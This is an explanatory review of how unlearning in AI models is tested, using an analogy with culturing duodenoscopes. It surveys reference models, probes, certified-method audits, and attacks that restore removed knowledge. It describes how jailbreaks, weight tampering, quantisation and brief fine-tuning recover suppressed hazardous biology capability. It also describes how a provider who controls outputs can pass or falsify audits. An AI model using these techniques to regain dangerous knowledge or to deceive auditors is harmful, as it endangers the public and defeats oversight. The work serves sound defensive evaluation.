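Hospitals in some countries routinely culture their endoscopes. American guidelines haven't recommended it, although since 2022 the FDA has advised hospitals to run a quality programme that includes culturing. The usual objections are cost and delay. The FDA accepts that some hospitals lack the resources. A hospital that can't spare a duodenoscope while the culture grows may use it on several patients before learning that it was contaminated.

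Desmond and colleagues found that of 61 positive cultures from endoscopes used on known carriers, only three grew a carbapenem-resistant organism that matched a patient's, and none of the three came from a duodenoscope. From this they conclude that culturing every endoscope may not be worthwhile everywhere, and that hospitals could focus on riskier instruments or on places where resistant bacteria are common.

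This low match rate is weaker evidence than it seems. A match required both organisms to be carbapenem-resistant, so an ordinary *E. coli* that passed from a patient to the endoscope and survived the cleaning would not have counted as one. The study also couldn't measure infections, because the hospital reprocessed and recultured every contaminated endoscope before using it again. Desmond's team similarly qualifies its own argument, saying that resistant bacteria on a reprocessed endoscope show a failure of disinfection and a possible risk to later patients, even if no patient has caught them.

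Culturing has also found instruments that were unfit for use. *Is Post-Reprocessing Microbiological Surveillance of Duodenoscopes Effective in Reducing the Potential Risk* describes an Italian hospital that began by testing its four duodenoscopes. Three were heavily contaminated, with counts of around 2,500 colonies for species such as *P. aeruginosa* and *K. pneumoniae*. After they failed three times in a row, the hospital sent them to the manufacturer. Once the hospital had audited its staff and improved its procedures, monthly cultures found only one more failure.

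Culturing is easiest to justify as a way for a hospital to monitor its cleaning, which is the purpose FDA gives for the protocol. A test that detects half of contaminated duodenoscopes is good enough for this. If 10% of a hospital's duodenoscopes were contaminated, 100 independent cultures would produce about five positives, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. But each duodenoscope that passed would still have about a 5% chance of being contaminated, so a negative result would be a poor basis for promising a patient a clean instrument.

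## Choosing a reference model and calibrating the tests of unlearning

A laboratory that cultures a duodenoscope hopes to find no *E. coli*, but zero is usually the wrong target for an unlearned model. A model never trained on text about a particular virus will still get about 25 of 100 four-option questions about it right by guessing. An unlearned model that gets 60 right has probably kept some of the knowledge. One that answers every question and gets only 5 right probably has too, because guessing would rarely produce so low a score. Testers therefore need to know what a model without the knowledge would score before they can interpret a result.

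### Matching a retrained model, or staying below a limit

Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data come out slightly different. Researchers therefore call an unlearning method exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on the retain set alone. No test could then distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one.

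Hardly any method for large models meets this standard, so most researchers relax it. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. Write X for the unlearned model and Y for the retrained one. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

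and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. S might be all the models that answer a certain question correctly. Suppose that 10% of retrained models would do so. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, at most about 11% of unlearned models may. With ε = 5 the multiplier is 148, and about 99% of unlearned models could answer correctly without breaking the guarantee. The δ is a small extra allowance, ideally close to zero.

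According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, other approximate methods are meant only to make a model behave like a retrained one on questions related to the forget set.

A developer worried about weapons may instead aim to keep the model's dangerous abilities below some limit, whatever data they came from. WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, measures progress towards that aim. Lower scores are better, and the test does not use a retrained model.

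A model can achieve either aim without the other. It could match its retrained counterpart and still be dangerous because of what it learned from the retain set, or score no better than chance on WMDP and still contain everything in the forget set.

### The case for a reference model

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for the first aim, and should judge unlearning against a reference model, ideally one retrained without the forget set. It argues that without this comparison, a falling score shows only that the model's output has changed.

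Many evaluations measure how much a model's answer overlaps with a stored correct answer, and count less overlap as better forgetting. A model that refuses every question therefore gets the best possible score. A model retrained without the data would try to answer and would sometimes be partly right, so it would score worse than the refusing model even though it had never seen the data.

Yoon and colleagues' other main argument concerns abilities that go beyond the forget set. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematical reasoning copied from a competitor's model without permission, and later has to make its model unlearn that reasoning. The model could refuse to solve the copied problems and still be better at mathematics in general because it was trained on them. The company can measure this improvement only by comparing its model with one that was never trained on the copied reasoning.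 If the comparison model is worse at mathematics, successful unlearning has to make the company's model worse too.

The main benchmarks differ in whether they include a reference model. TOFU, which tests unlearning of invented authors, comes with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues found later studies that used TOFU's questions without it. WMDP has no reference model, so Yoon and colleagues classify it as a measure of suppression.

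Retraining a frontier model for every deletion may be too expensive, so Yoon and colleagues allow a developer to use a substitute, as long as the developer states what it approximates and what it misses. If the forget set was added during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only the fine-tuning. A pair of smaller models, or the last copy saved before the forget set was added, may also work.

Stopping a model from answering is often enough when the only concern is what users see. For a dangerous capability, the developer mostly cares about the limit of what the model can do, and the reference model matters as evidence that the knowledge is no longer there for someone to recover.

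### What a reference model costs and what it still knows

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call retraining from scratch "often prohibitively" expensive for today's largest models. SISA, a method Xue and colleagues describe, reduces the retraining needed. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains one sub-model on each, and combines them. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the data. This gives exact unlearning, but only for a model built this way from the start. It also saves little retraining if the material on a dangerous subject is scattered across every shard.

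A reference model may also still have the capability. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data held no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Some personal photographs in the data showed the character, and the generator can still draw him. Similarly, a model trained without several hundred papers on making a virus spread more easily might work out much of their content from textbooks and papers on related viruses. A user could also paste the missing information into the prompt.

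The developer could enlarge the forget set to cover those other sources, but Bogen and colleagues point out that there is no natural place to stop. The capability survives if the set is too narrow, and a set broad enough to remove it may also remove much of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Exact unlearning can therefore completely remove the influence of the forget set and still leave the model dangerous.

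The same problem makes it hard to test unlearning without a reference model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested whether unlearned models assigned forgotten facts probabilities as low as those of new facts. On TOFU, this test rejected all 16 candidate models in each of three runs. The retrained reference would have failed too, because TOFU's retained data make the forgotten answers fairly easy to guess. Without the reference, a tester can't tell whether a model has memorized a fact or can infer it from the retained data.

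Retraining also gives a different model each time. Yang and Yeung retrained reference models repeatedly in five families of small models and compared the probabilities they gave to the same facts. In the typical family, the probabilities for nine facts in ten differed by a factor of no more than about 2.5 (0.93 nats, measured as a difference in natural logarithms). In the noisiest family, the corresponding factor was more than 18 (2.92 nats). A tester with a single reference model could easily mistake differences of this size for leftover knowledge.

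### How the main methods act on a model

The tests are easier to understand with a rough idea of what unlearning methods do. A language model converts text into numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new activations from the ones it receives, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next word.

Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the forget set, making its text less probable, while training normally on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but it measures that probability relative to the original model's, which limits the strength of its updates. When the input concerns the forget set, representation misdirection (RMU) pushes one layer's activations in a random direction, so that later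 layers receive no useful information.

None of these methods is designed to reproduce a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues classify NPO as suppressing output and RMU as scrambling internal representations. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the gradient-based methods and found none that produced a model equivalent to a retrained one.

### Testing the tests on models with known contents

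In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models whose contents were known in advance and used them as controls for the tests of unlearning, similar to the controls that device laboratories use.

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birthplace from a list of 12 real cities. Of these, 48 formed the forget set and 60 the retain set. The other 48 never appeared in any training data, so changes in the answers about them would show how much a method disturbed the model in general. The experiment used two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million).

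One version of each model learned all the facts and answered every question about the forget set correctly. Another version, trained from the same base model without the forget set, named the right city 2 to 6% of the time, compared with about 8% expected from blind guessing.

To make a third version, which hid the facts, Kaleem applied NPO to a model that had learned them, updating only the upper layers and freezing the lower ones. This version no longer gave the right answers, but its frozen layers computed exactly what they had before, so they still held anything they had encoded about the facts.

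Kaleem then ran several tests on each version:

- Behaviour was the share of questions for which the model ranked the right city first, both in the phrasings used in training and in new ones.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read the answer from a layer's activations. It learned from other people what the activations look like when the answer is, say, Cairo, and then tried to identify the city of someone it had not seen.
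- The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and feeds them straight into the model's final output step, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there.
- Relearning gain was the improvement on half the forgotten people after brief training on the other half.

Kaleem compared the results using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a forgotten person's score from the tested model is higher than one from the never-taught model, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the test can't distinguish the two models. At 1 the tested model always scores higher and at 0 it always scores lower, so both values separate the models perfectly.

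Behavioural tests barely separated the models that hid the facts from those never taught them, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the training phrasings and 0.51 to 0.58 on new ones. The internal tests did much better, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 1.00. Comparisons between never-taught models from different training runs mostly gave values near 0.5, as they should.

The experiment also shows how a positive control can reveal bugs in the test software. In an earlier, unpublished version, a bug shifted the positions of words in some prompts to GPT-2. The model that knew every fact scored only 38% on the forget set, then 100% once Kaleem fixed the bug. A tester who had only an unlearned model could have mistaken the lower score for successful forgetting.

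### Where probes and relearning disagree

With the tests calibrated, Kaleem applied them to ordinary unlearning, in which NPO could change every layer and RMU changed several. To make the comparison fair, a model had to answer at most 15% of forget questions correctly, keep at least 80% of the original's accuracy on retained facts, and predict ordinary text almost as well as before. Gradient difference never met these limits on either model. RMU met them only on Qwen3, where NPO mostly needed a looser limit.

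The table gives the AUROC of each test against the never-taught model.

| Test | Models hiding the facts | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

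After unlearning with RMU, the probe found no more trace of the facts than in a model that never had them, yet the unlearned model relearned them far more easily than the other model learned them. A developer who relied on the probe alone to decide when to stop unlearning would have stopped too early.

Kaleem reports the same conflict for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. With 48 people in each comparison, independent scores from two identical models would give an AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases. NPO's relearning scores on Qwen3 were 0.58 to 0.61, which is within that range and almost the same as its probe scores at the last layer.

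The conflict is clearer when scores are rescaled so that the never-taught model is at 0 and a model with the facts is at 1. On Qwen3, NPO scores 0.01 to 0.11 on a probe of block 21 of 28, but 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. Kaleem warns that the rescaled scores are unstable when the two models' original scores are close together. Kaleem also used only one never-taught model for relearning, so the chance variation in that result is unknown.

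### Forgotten answers that are too unlikely

The last row of the table comes from the simplest test, which needs only the probability that the model assigns to the right city. Nothing in the never-taught GPT-2's training would lead it to favour or avoid a person's true birthplace, and it assigned that city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, or about one in 8,000. The two models unlearned with NPO assigned it −33 nats (about one in 200 trillion) and −36 nats.

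Every unlearned model in the study gave the forgotten answers a far lower probability than a model never taught them did. General damage explains part of the drop, because NPO also lowered the log-probability of correct answers about people who were in no model's training data, by 10 to 17 nats. The forgotten answers fell by a further 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. RMU caused a much smaller drop, about 8 nats in all, and most of it was specific to the forget set.

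This test takes little compute, and it flagged models that had passed the probes. But every unlearned model in the study failed it, and the only models known to lack the facts altogether are those that never learned them. The test may therefore detect that someone has run an unlearning method, whether or not the facts remain in the model. An overly low probability is good evidence that a model differs from a retrained one, but weaker evidence that anyone could recover the facts from it.

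Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung as having independently found the same gap of about 2.8 nats, but this seems to be a misreading. Yang and Yeung report negative log-probabilities, where a lower number means a higher probability, so their 2.82 nats is a sign of leftover knowledge. Some of their models matched the reference on phrasings used in training, but made the forgotten facts about 17 times too probable when the wording was new. Yang and Yeung do support Kaleem elsewhere. They report that NPO and gradient ascent pushed the probability of the forgotten facts well below the reference model's level.

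A similar problem affects membership inference, a family of tests that estimate whether a given example was in the training data. Auditors often count an example as forgotten once such a test no longer identifies it as training data. Sun, Wei and Zou (2026) argue in *SMI* that unlearned examples occupy a different part of the model's internal space from examples it never saw. A test that checks only for the usual signs of training will miss these unlearned examples and so overstate how much the model has forgotten.

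### How far the calibration reaches

Kaleem's study has a single author and tested two models, both tiny by current standards, on one-word facts about invented people. Knowledge of how to carry out a laboratory procedure is spread over many facts and skills, so a probe may not find it as easily as a birthplace. In the models where the facts were hidden, they were in unchanged lower layers. A test that finds facts there could miss facts hidden differently, just as a brush that reaches one crevice of a duodenoscope may miss another.

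Even so, the exercise ruled out one plausible test. An earlier version of the study counted a change as specific to the forget set if activations for forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for people the model had never encountered. Kaleem tried this rule on LEACE, a technique that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use. LEACE failed the rule at every layer of GPT-2, while a Qwen3 model that still held the facts in its frozen layers passed.

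Clean models also have to pass the tests, and Yang and Yeung checked this on 45 combinations of small models and training runs. They set fixed limits for how well an unlearned model should retain other facts and how closely it should return to its original state after relearning. The retrained reference met all the criteria in only one of the 45 cases. The original model, which had learned the retained facts and unlearned nothing, failed the limit for retained facts in 41 cases. Without these controls, they might have concluded that no unlearning method works, when the problem was the limits.

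One of their tests did distinguish the original model from the reference. It compares the forgotten facts with similar facts the model never learned, using phrasings not used in training or unlearning. It rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But in 12 of the 45 cases, a model that still held the facts and concealed them passed every test that did not involve further training.

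### Twelve methods for image classifiers

Most unlearning methods were first developed for image classifiers, which are easier to study because they output a single label. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on a classifier that had to forget one class, such as birds. After most of the methods, the classifier recognised about 0% of bird pictures.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features most specific to birds. They moved those features in the unlearned model towards, and well past, their values in the original model, and checked whether the classifier recognised birds again. For several unlearning methods, the share of birds it recognised rose from 0% to 100%.

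Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress what they should delete, but their own control makes this hard to accept in full. One of the 12 methods was retraining without any bird pictures, and that model went from 0% to between 96% and nearly 100%, depending on the layer. They reason that it got its bird features from its starting checkpoint, which had been pretrained on a huge general collection of images. If so, it was not a clean negative control, because the retraining undid only the last stage of learning.

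Some of what the test detects may also come from the test itself, because it copies bird features in from the original model. Running it on a classifier pretrained without birds would show how much. One method that resets whole layers stayed at 0% throughout, so the test can give a negative result. That result is uncertain, though, because the reset may have left later layers unable to use the copied features.

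### Mathematical guarantees that failed an audit

Some methods come with a proof that they achieve (ε, δ)-unlearning. Like the validation of a cleaning procedure, the proof applies only if the conditions it assumes hold in use.

*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning passed, but those that use Fisher or Hessian matrices to estimate what the weights would have been without the forget set failed, even when they were formally certified.

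*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) audits a Hessian method whose proof assumes a convex loss, meaning that the model's error forms a bowl with no separate valleys. This is true of some simple statistical models but not of neural networks.

The auditor randomly picks half of a pool of examples, trains a model on that half together with the retain set, and then uses the method to unlearn that half. A classifier then predicts which examples were in it. If unlearning worked, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the more accurate it is, the larger ε must be. For the Hessian method on a neural network, ε was at least 142.5, with 95% confidence. The multiplier e^ε therefore has at least 62 digits, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

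Two methods whose proofs did apply to the network passed the audit. One of them, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), adds random noise while fine-tuning on the retain set, and its proof needs no assumption about the loss. Two of the audit's three authors helped develop this method.

Passing this audit is weaker evidence than failing it. For the noisy method, the measured bound stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the guaranteed ε at 100,000, which would permit practically anything. Either the method removes far more than its guarantee requires, or the audit couldn't detect what remained. They raise this question and report that the measured and guaranteed values were much closer on simple convex problems. They also audited the certified methods in batches of 750 images and the others one image at a time, so the two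 groups weren't tested in quite the same way.

The two audits reach different conclusions about fine-tuning on the retain set. Ye and colleagues count it as effective, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues found an ε of at least about 80 on the image data. The second audit is probably more sensitive because its auditor knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, and can repeat the whole process many times, which is more access than most outsiders will ever have to a commercial model.

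### What an auditor needs to see

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider who controls a model's outputs can pass checks based only on those outputs. It concludes that an auditor needs to run both the original and the unlearned model and read their internal activations. The auditor also needs some retained data similar to the forget set, to distinguish targeted change from a general shift in the model.

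The tests described here differ a good deal in what they require.

| What the auditor has | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Accuracy on the forget set, in old and new phrasings |
| Probabilities, and a reference model | Comparing the forgotten answers with the never-taught level |
| Activations from the models | Linear probes and the logit lens |
| Weights, and permission to train them | Relearning, compared with a reference model |

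Shankar and colleagues note that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only ask questions. This assumes too little access for a model whose weights anyone can download. An auditor should have at least as much access as the most capable person who might try to recover the knowledge.

Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can't prove that a model has unlearned something. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that different datasets can lead to exactly the same model, so the weights alone can't show which data produced them. They conclude that the only claim an auditor could check is that the developer ran a particular algorithm. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) takes up this idea, treating verification as a security problem and giving a cryptographic definition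 of what the developer has to prove.

Proof that the procedure was followed may be what matters to a person who wants their data deleted. But it doesn't show that a dangerous capability is gone, just as a complete cleaning log doesn't show that a duodenoscope is free of contamination.

Giving an auditor access to the model can also expose a private forget set. An auditor who can probe a model closely enough to find traces of someone's medical records can learn about those records. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, study the case in which the model's owner and the auditor distrust each other, since the owner may falsify evidence and the auditor may pry. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes giving auditors an internal signal that ordinary users can't see. Developers who unlearn weapons knowledge face a similar problem, because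 the auditor needs the dangerous material in the forget set to write the test questions.

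## Trying to restore the capability that unlearning should have removed

The practical way to test whether an unlearned model has lost the knowledge in the forget set is to try to restore that knowledge. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can try this too, as can customers of companies that offer fine-tuning. If a few minutes of unrelated training restores the capability, the unlearning only suppressed it.

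Hospitals can seldom test a duodenoscope this hard, because taking one apart may ruin it. In Paris, doing so also destroyed the evidence. A model is a set of files, so a tester can copy it, wreck the copy and start again from the original as often as needed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) recommend testing models under harsher conditions than developers expect in use, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times their intended load.

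Testers can begin with attempts that take seconds and work up to ones that require some of the forgotten material.

### Asking again in other words

The easiest test is to rephrase the question. Earlier work had found that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, were ineffective against unlearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues got them to work by applying them more carefully, as they report in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024).

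Asking the same question many times can also help recover knowledge that unlearning should have removed. LUNAR is an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations so that it replies that it doesn't know. When an independent tester questioned a small language model treated with LUNAR, the model answered correctly in about 5% of single attempts, but it answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once in sixteen attempts. A model without the knowledge would also do better with sixteen guesses, so this result needs to be compared with results from such a model.

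For an image classifier, the equivalent is to alter the picture slightly. Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, took classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture and searched for changes of at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255 that would make a classifier recognise the class again. One unlearning method had reduced recognition to 0%, and altering the pictures raised it to 98.3%. A classifier retrained without the class stayed at 0% even when the changes were twice as large. This contrast may exaggerate how much the unlearned classifier kept, because a classifier that has never used a label may be hard to push towards it for that reason alone.

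Che and colleagues measured how much a tester who changes only the prompts would miss. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's openly released model, and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks searched for prompts, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table shows how the original model and the models produced by four of the methods scored on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

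| Model | Before attack | Best attack by prompt | Best attack by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A developer who tested representation rerouting with prompts alone would have seen a score close to chance, although most of the knowledge was still recoverable. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it damaged the model badly, cutting the score for its written answers from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

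Tampering is also a useful test for models whose weights nobody outside the company will have access to. On 64 of the 65 model versions in the study, fine-tuning restored at least as much of the removed capability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran prompt attacks that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might bring out, although all 65 versions came from one original model.

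### Rounding the weights

People often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it will run on cheaper hardware. This is called quantisation, and it can undo unlearning by accident. Suppose the quantised model can store only multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. A larger change, from 0.32 to 0.41, would survive because 0.41 rounds to 0.4.

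Unlearning methods often change a model's weights only slightly, because large changes tend to damage its other abilities. Quantisation rounds the weights to lower precision, so it could cancel many of these small changes at once. Che and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) showing that unlearning can be brittle under quantisation.

Testing a model by quantising it requires no training and no knowledge of the forget set. A user might also quantise a model without intending to restore anything, so developers should test an unlearned model at every precision people are likely to use. But passing this test is weak evidence that the capability has been removed. LUNAR's developers reported that it withstood quantisation, but an independent tester recovered 45% of the answers by shifting the activations in one layer.

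### Training on unrelated data

Łucki and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. These examples can't teach a model much biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

A small replication in 2026 used training data less related to the removed knowledge, training six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. For the version unlearned with RMU, the score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%.

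The score of the version unlearned with gradient difference also rose, from 26.4% to 54.1%, but so did its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had apparently left the model unable to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the mathematics restored that ability. The model had probably retained some of the biology all along, but being able to reason again would also have improved its guesses.

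Training on unrelated data doesn't always restore the removed capability. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested methods related to RMU and found that a small number of samples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. A failed attempt with unrelated data is therefore a poor reason to stop testing.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment with harmless data. An image classifier was trained on 50,000 small photographs and then made to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Typical pictures would not have tested forgetting, because a classifier can recognise a typical aeroplane even in a photograph it was not trained on.

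After unlearning with several methods, the classifier recognised about half of the 500 pictures, roughly as many as a classifier retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned each classifier on the retain set alone. With several unlearning methods, recognition of the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning had included none of them. The retrained classifier still recognised only about half. Since the unlearned and retrained classifiers had the same further training, the pictures' influence must have survived the unlearning.

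### Training on related data

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models on text that was related to the forgotten material but didn't contain the answers. In one experiment, models had unlearned the hazardous material behind the WMDP benchmark using five different methods. The researchers fine-tuned them on general background text from public sources and had GPT-4 score their answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning cut the average to between 1.06 and 2.19, and fine-tuning on the background text raised it back to between 4.97 and 6.2.

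Three of the five relearned models scored slightly higher than the original, which recovery alone can't explain. The scoring may have been noisy, or the new text may have taught the models something or made them more likely to answer. Training a model that had never been trained on the material on the same text would have shown how much of the rise came from the text.

A simpler experiment by the same team gives clearer evidence. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Further training on lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back in every test. Training on lists of women's names brought it back 20% of the time, and training on gibberish 9%. Recovery also depended on the strength of the original association. When the pair had appeared only once in each training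 list instead of seven times, no amount of relearning they tried recovered it.

Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the new text is more closely related to the forgotten text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence structure matters more than topic. They point out that an earlier benchmark, which had attributed the effect to topic, used sets of related text of different sizes, so some models received more training steps than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and took its best score at any step, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared.

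They then separated the two explanations using TOFU's invented authors. They made the model forget the full names of certain authors, then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. In one case, training on the first set restored none of the forgotten names even after many steps, while training on the second quickly restored them.

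This result is good evidence of suppression, because the second set never mentioned the missing names. It also suggests that the mathematics problems and the women's names may have worked because they resembled the forgotten material in form. Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, and report that this makes relearning harder. Testers should therefore include training data that copies the format of the forgotten material, as well as data on the same subject.

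### Training on part of the forget set

The most demanding test is to train the model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether others return. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed this test so that the facts used for training could not reveal the facts used for testing. For example, knowing the year of one historical event doesn't help guess the year of another.

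They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions and made the model unlearn all five. They then fine-tuned it on four parts and tested it on the fifth. To score the result, they used a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part ÷ original model's accuracy on it

with both models measured after the same fine-tuning. For facts the model had learned in its original training, every method that left its other abilities largely intact had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

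The recovery rate counts lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge left will score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

Che and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can recover unlearned capabilities. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and recovered more than 30 percentage points on WMDP for every unlearning method that had kept the model useful. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

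### Giving the same training to a model that never knew

If a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model, for example on biology papers, and its score rises, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned something new from the papers. To tell which, the tester gives the same training to a model that never had the capability and compares their scores afterwards.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers needed for such a comparison, using TOFU and a version of Llama with about a billion weights. The score, extraction strength, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a forgotten answer the model can complete word for word, given its beginning. The further training used a mixture of forgotten and retained data.

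| Model | Before further training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.205 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.637 |

Before the further training, the RMU model scored only 0.041 higher than the model that had never seen the forget set. Afterwards, it scored 0.671 higher. The training data included forgotten facts, so the RMU model could have relearned some of them, but the same data raised the other model's score by only 0.007. If learning contributed about as much to both models' scores, it accounts for 0.007 of the RMU model's gain, and the other 0.630, or 99%, came from knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

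Final scores are a safer guide than gains to whether an unlearned model kept the capability. Suppose unlearning pushes a model so far from the right answers that it scores 5% on four-option questions, and brief training raises its score to 27%, a gain of 22 points. If the same training takes a never-trained model from 25% to 27%, the two end up equal, and the test gives no evidence that the unlearned model kept anything. The training may only have stopped it from avoiding the right answers.

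Deeb and Roger ran a similar control with randomly generated names and birth years. They trained a model that had never seen this data on four parts of it and tested the model on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model learned little or nothing about the fifth part from the other four.

The control also changes how to interpret another of the paper's results. When a model learned the birth years in a short fine-tuning and then unlearned them through gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original scored close to 100%, the never-trained model would have about the same rate. These methods may have removed the birth years, or they may have hidden them where the test couldn't reach. RMU's recovery rate was still high.

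Facts added in a brief fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. TOFU and Kaleem's calibration study both use invented people whose details were added by brief fine-tuning, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on weapons knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of documents. A developer usually has no model of the same size that was never trained on such knowledge, unless it has trained one on filtered data. The next best option is to use facts that can't be inferred from one another, as Deeb and Roger did.

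### When the score returns without the knowledge

A multiple-choice test can also make recovery look larger than it is. A second attack in the 2026 replication removed one direction from the activations of two models unlearned with RMU and a variant of it. Their WMDP biology scores rose from 28.0% to 53.9% and from 34.3% to 57.9%.

The tester then had the models explain their reasoning on questions where their answer had changed, and judged that only 40% and 47% of these responses showed genuine recovery. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer, didn't support it or made no sense. A model can pick the right multiple-choice answer for many reasons, so a correct choice doesn't show that it can provide working instructions.

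The low share doesn't mean the other answers were all lucky, because even on questions these models had answered correctly both before and after the attack, only 60 to 63% of the explanations were sound. Much of the incoherence therefore seems to come from damage done by the unlearning. The samples were small, and one person judged what counted as genuine.

Hu and colleagues similarly found that, after unlearning with RMU, they could easily restore a model's score on multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences. Testers should therefore have the model write full answers and compare them with the original model's. A low share of genuine answers isn't reassuring by itself, because someone with more time could repair the model's writing.

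### What recovery costs

Developers of unlearning methods can reasonably object that any capability will return with enough training. A model that can learn biology can learn it again, so even a perfect method would fail a test that counts any recovery as failure, however much training it takes.

The useful measure is how much training it takes to restore the capability, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppose a model that never had the capability needs 5,000 examples to reach 60% on a test, while an unlearned model needs 50, or 1% as many. Most of the effect of the original training on this capability then remains. If the unlearned model needed 4,500 examples, or 90% as many, unlearning would have removed nearly all of the advantage it had from that training.

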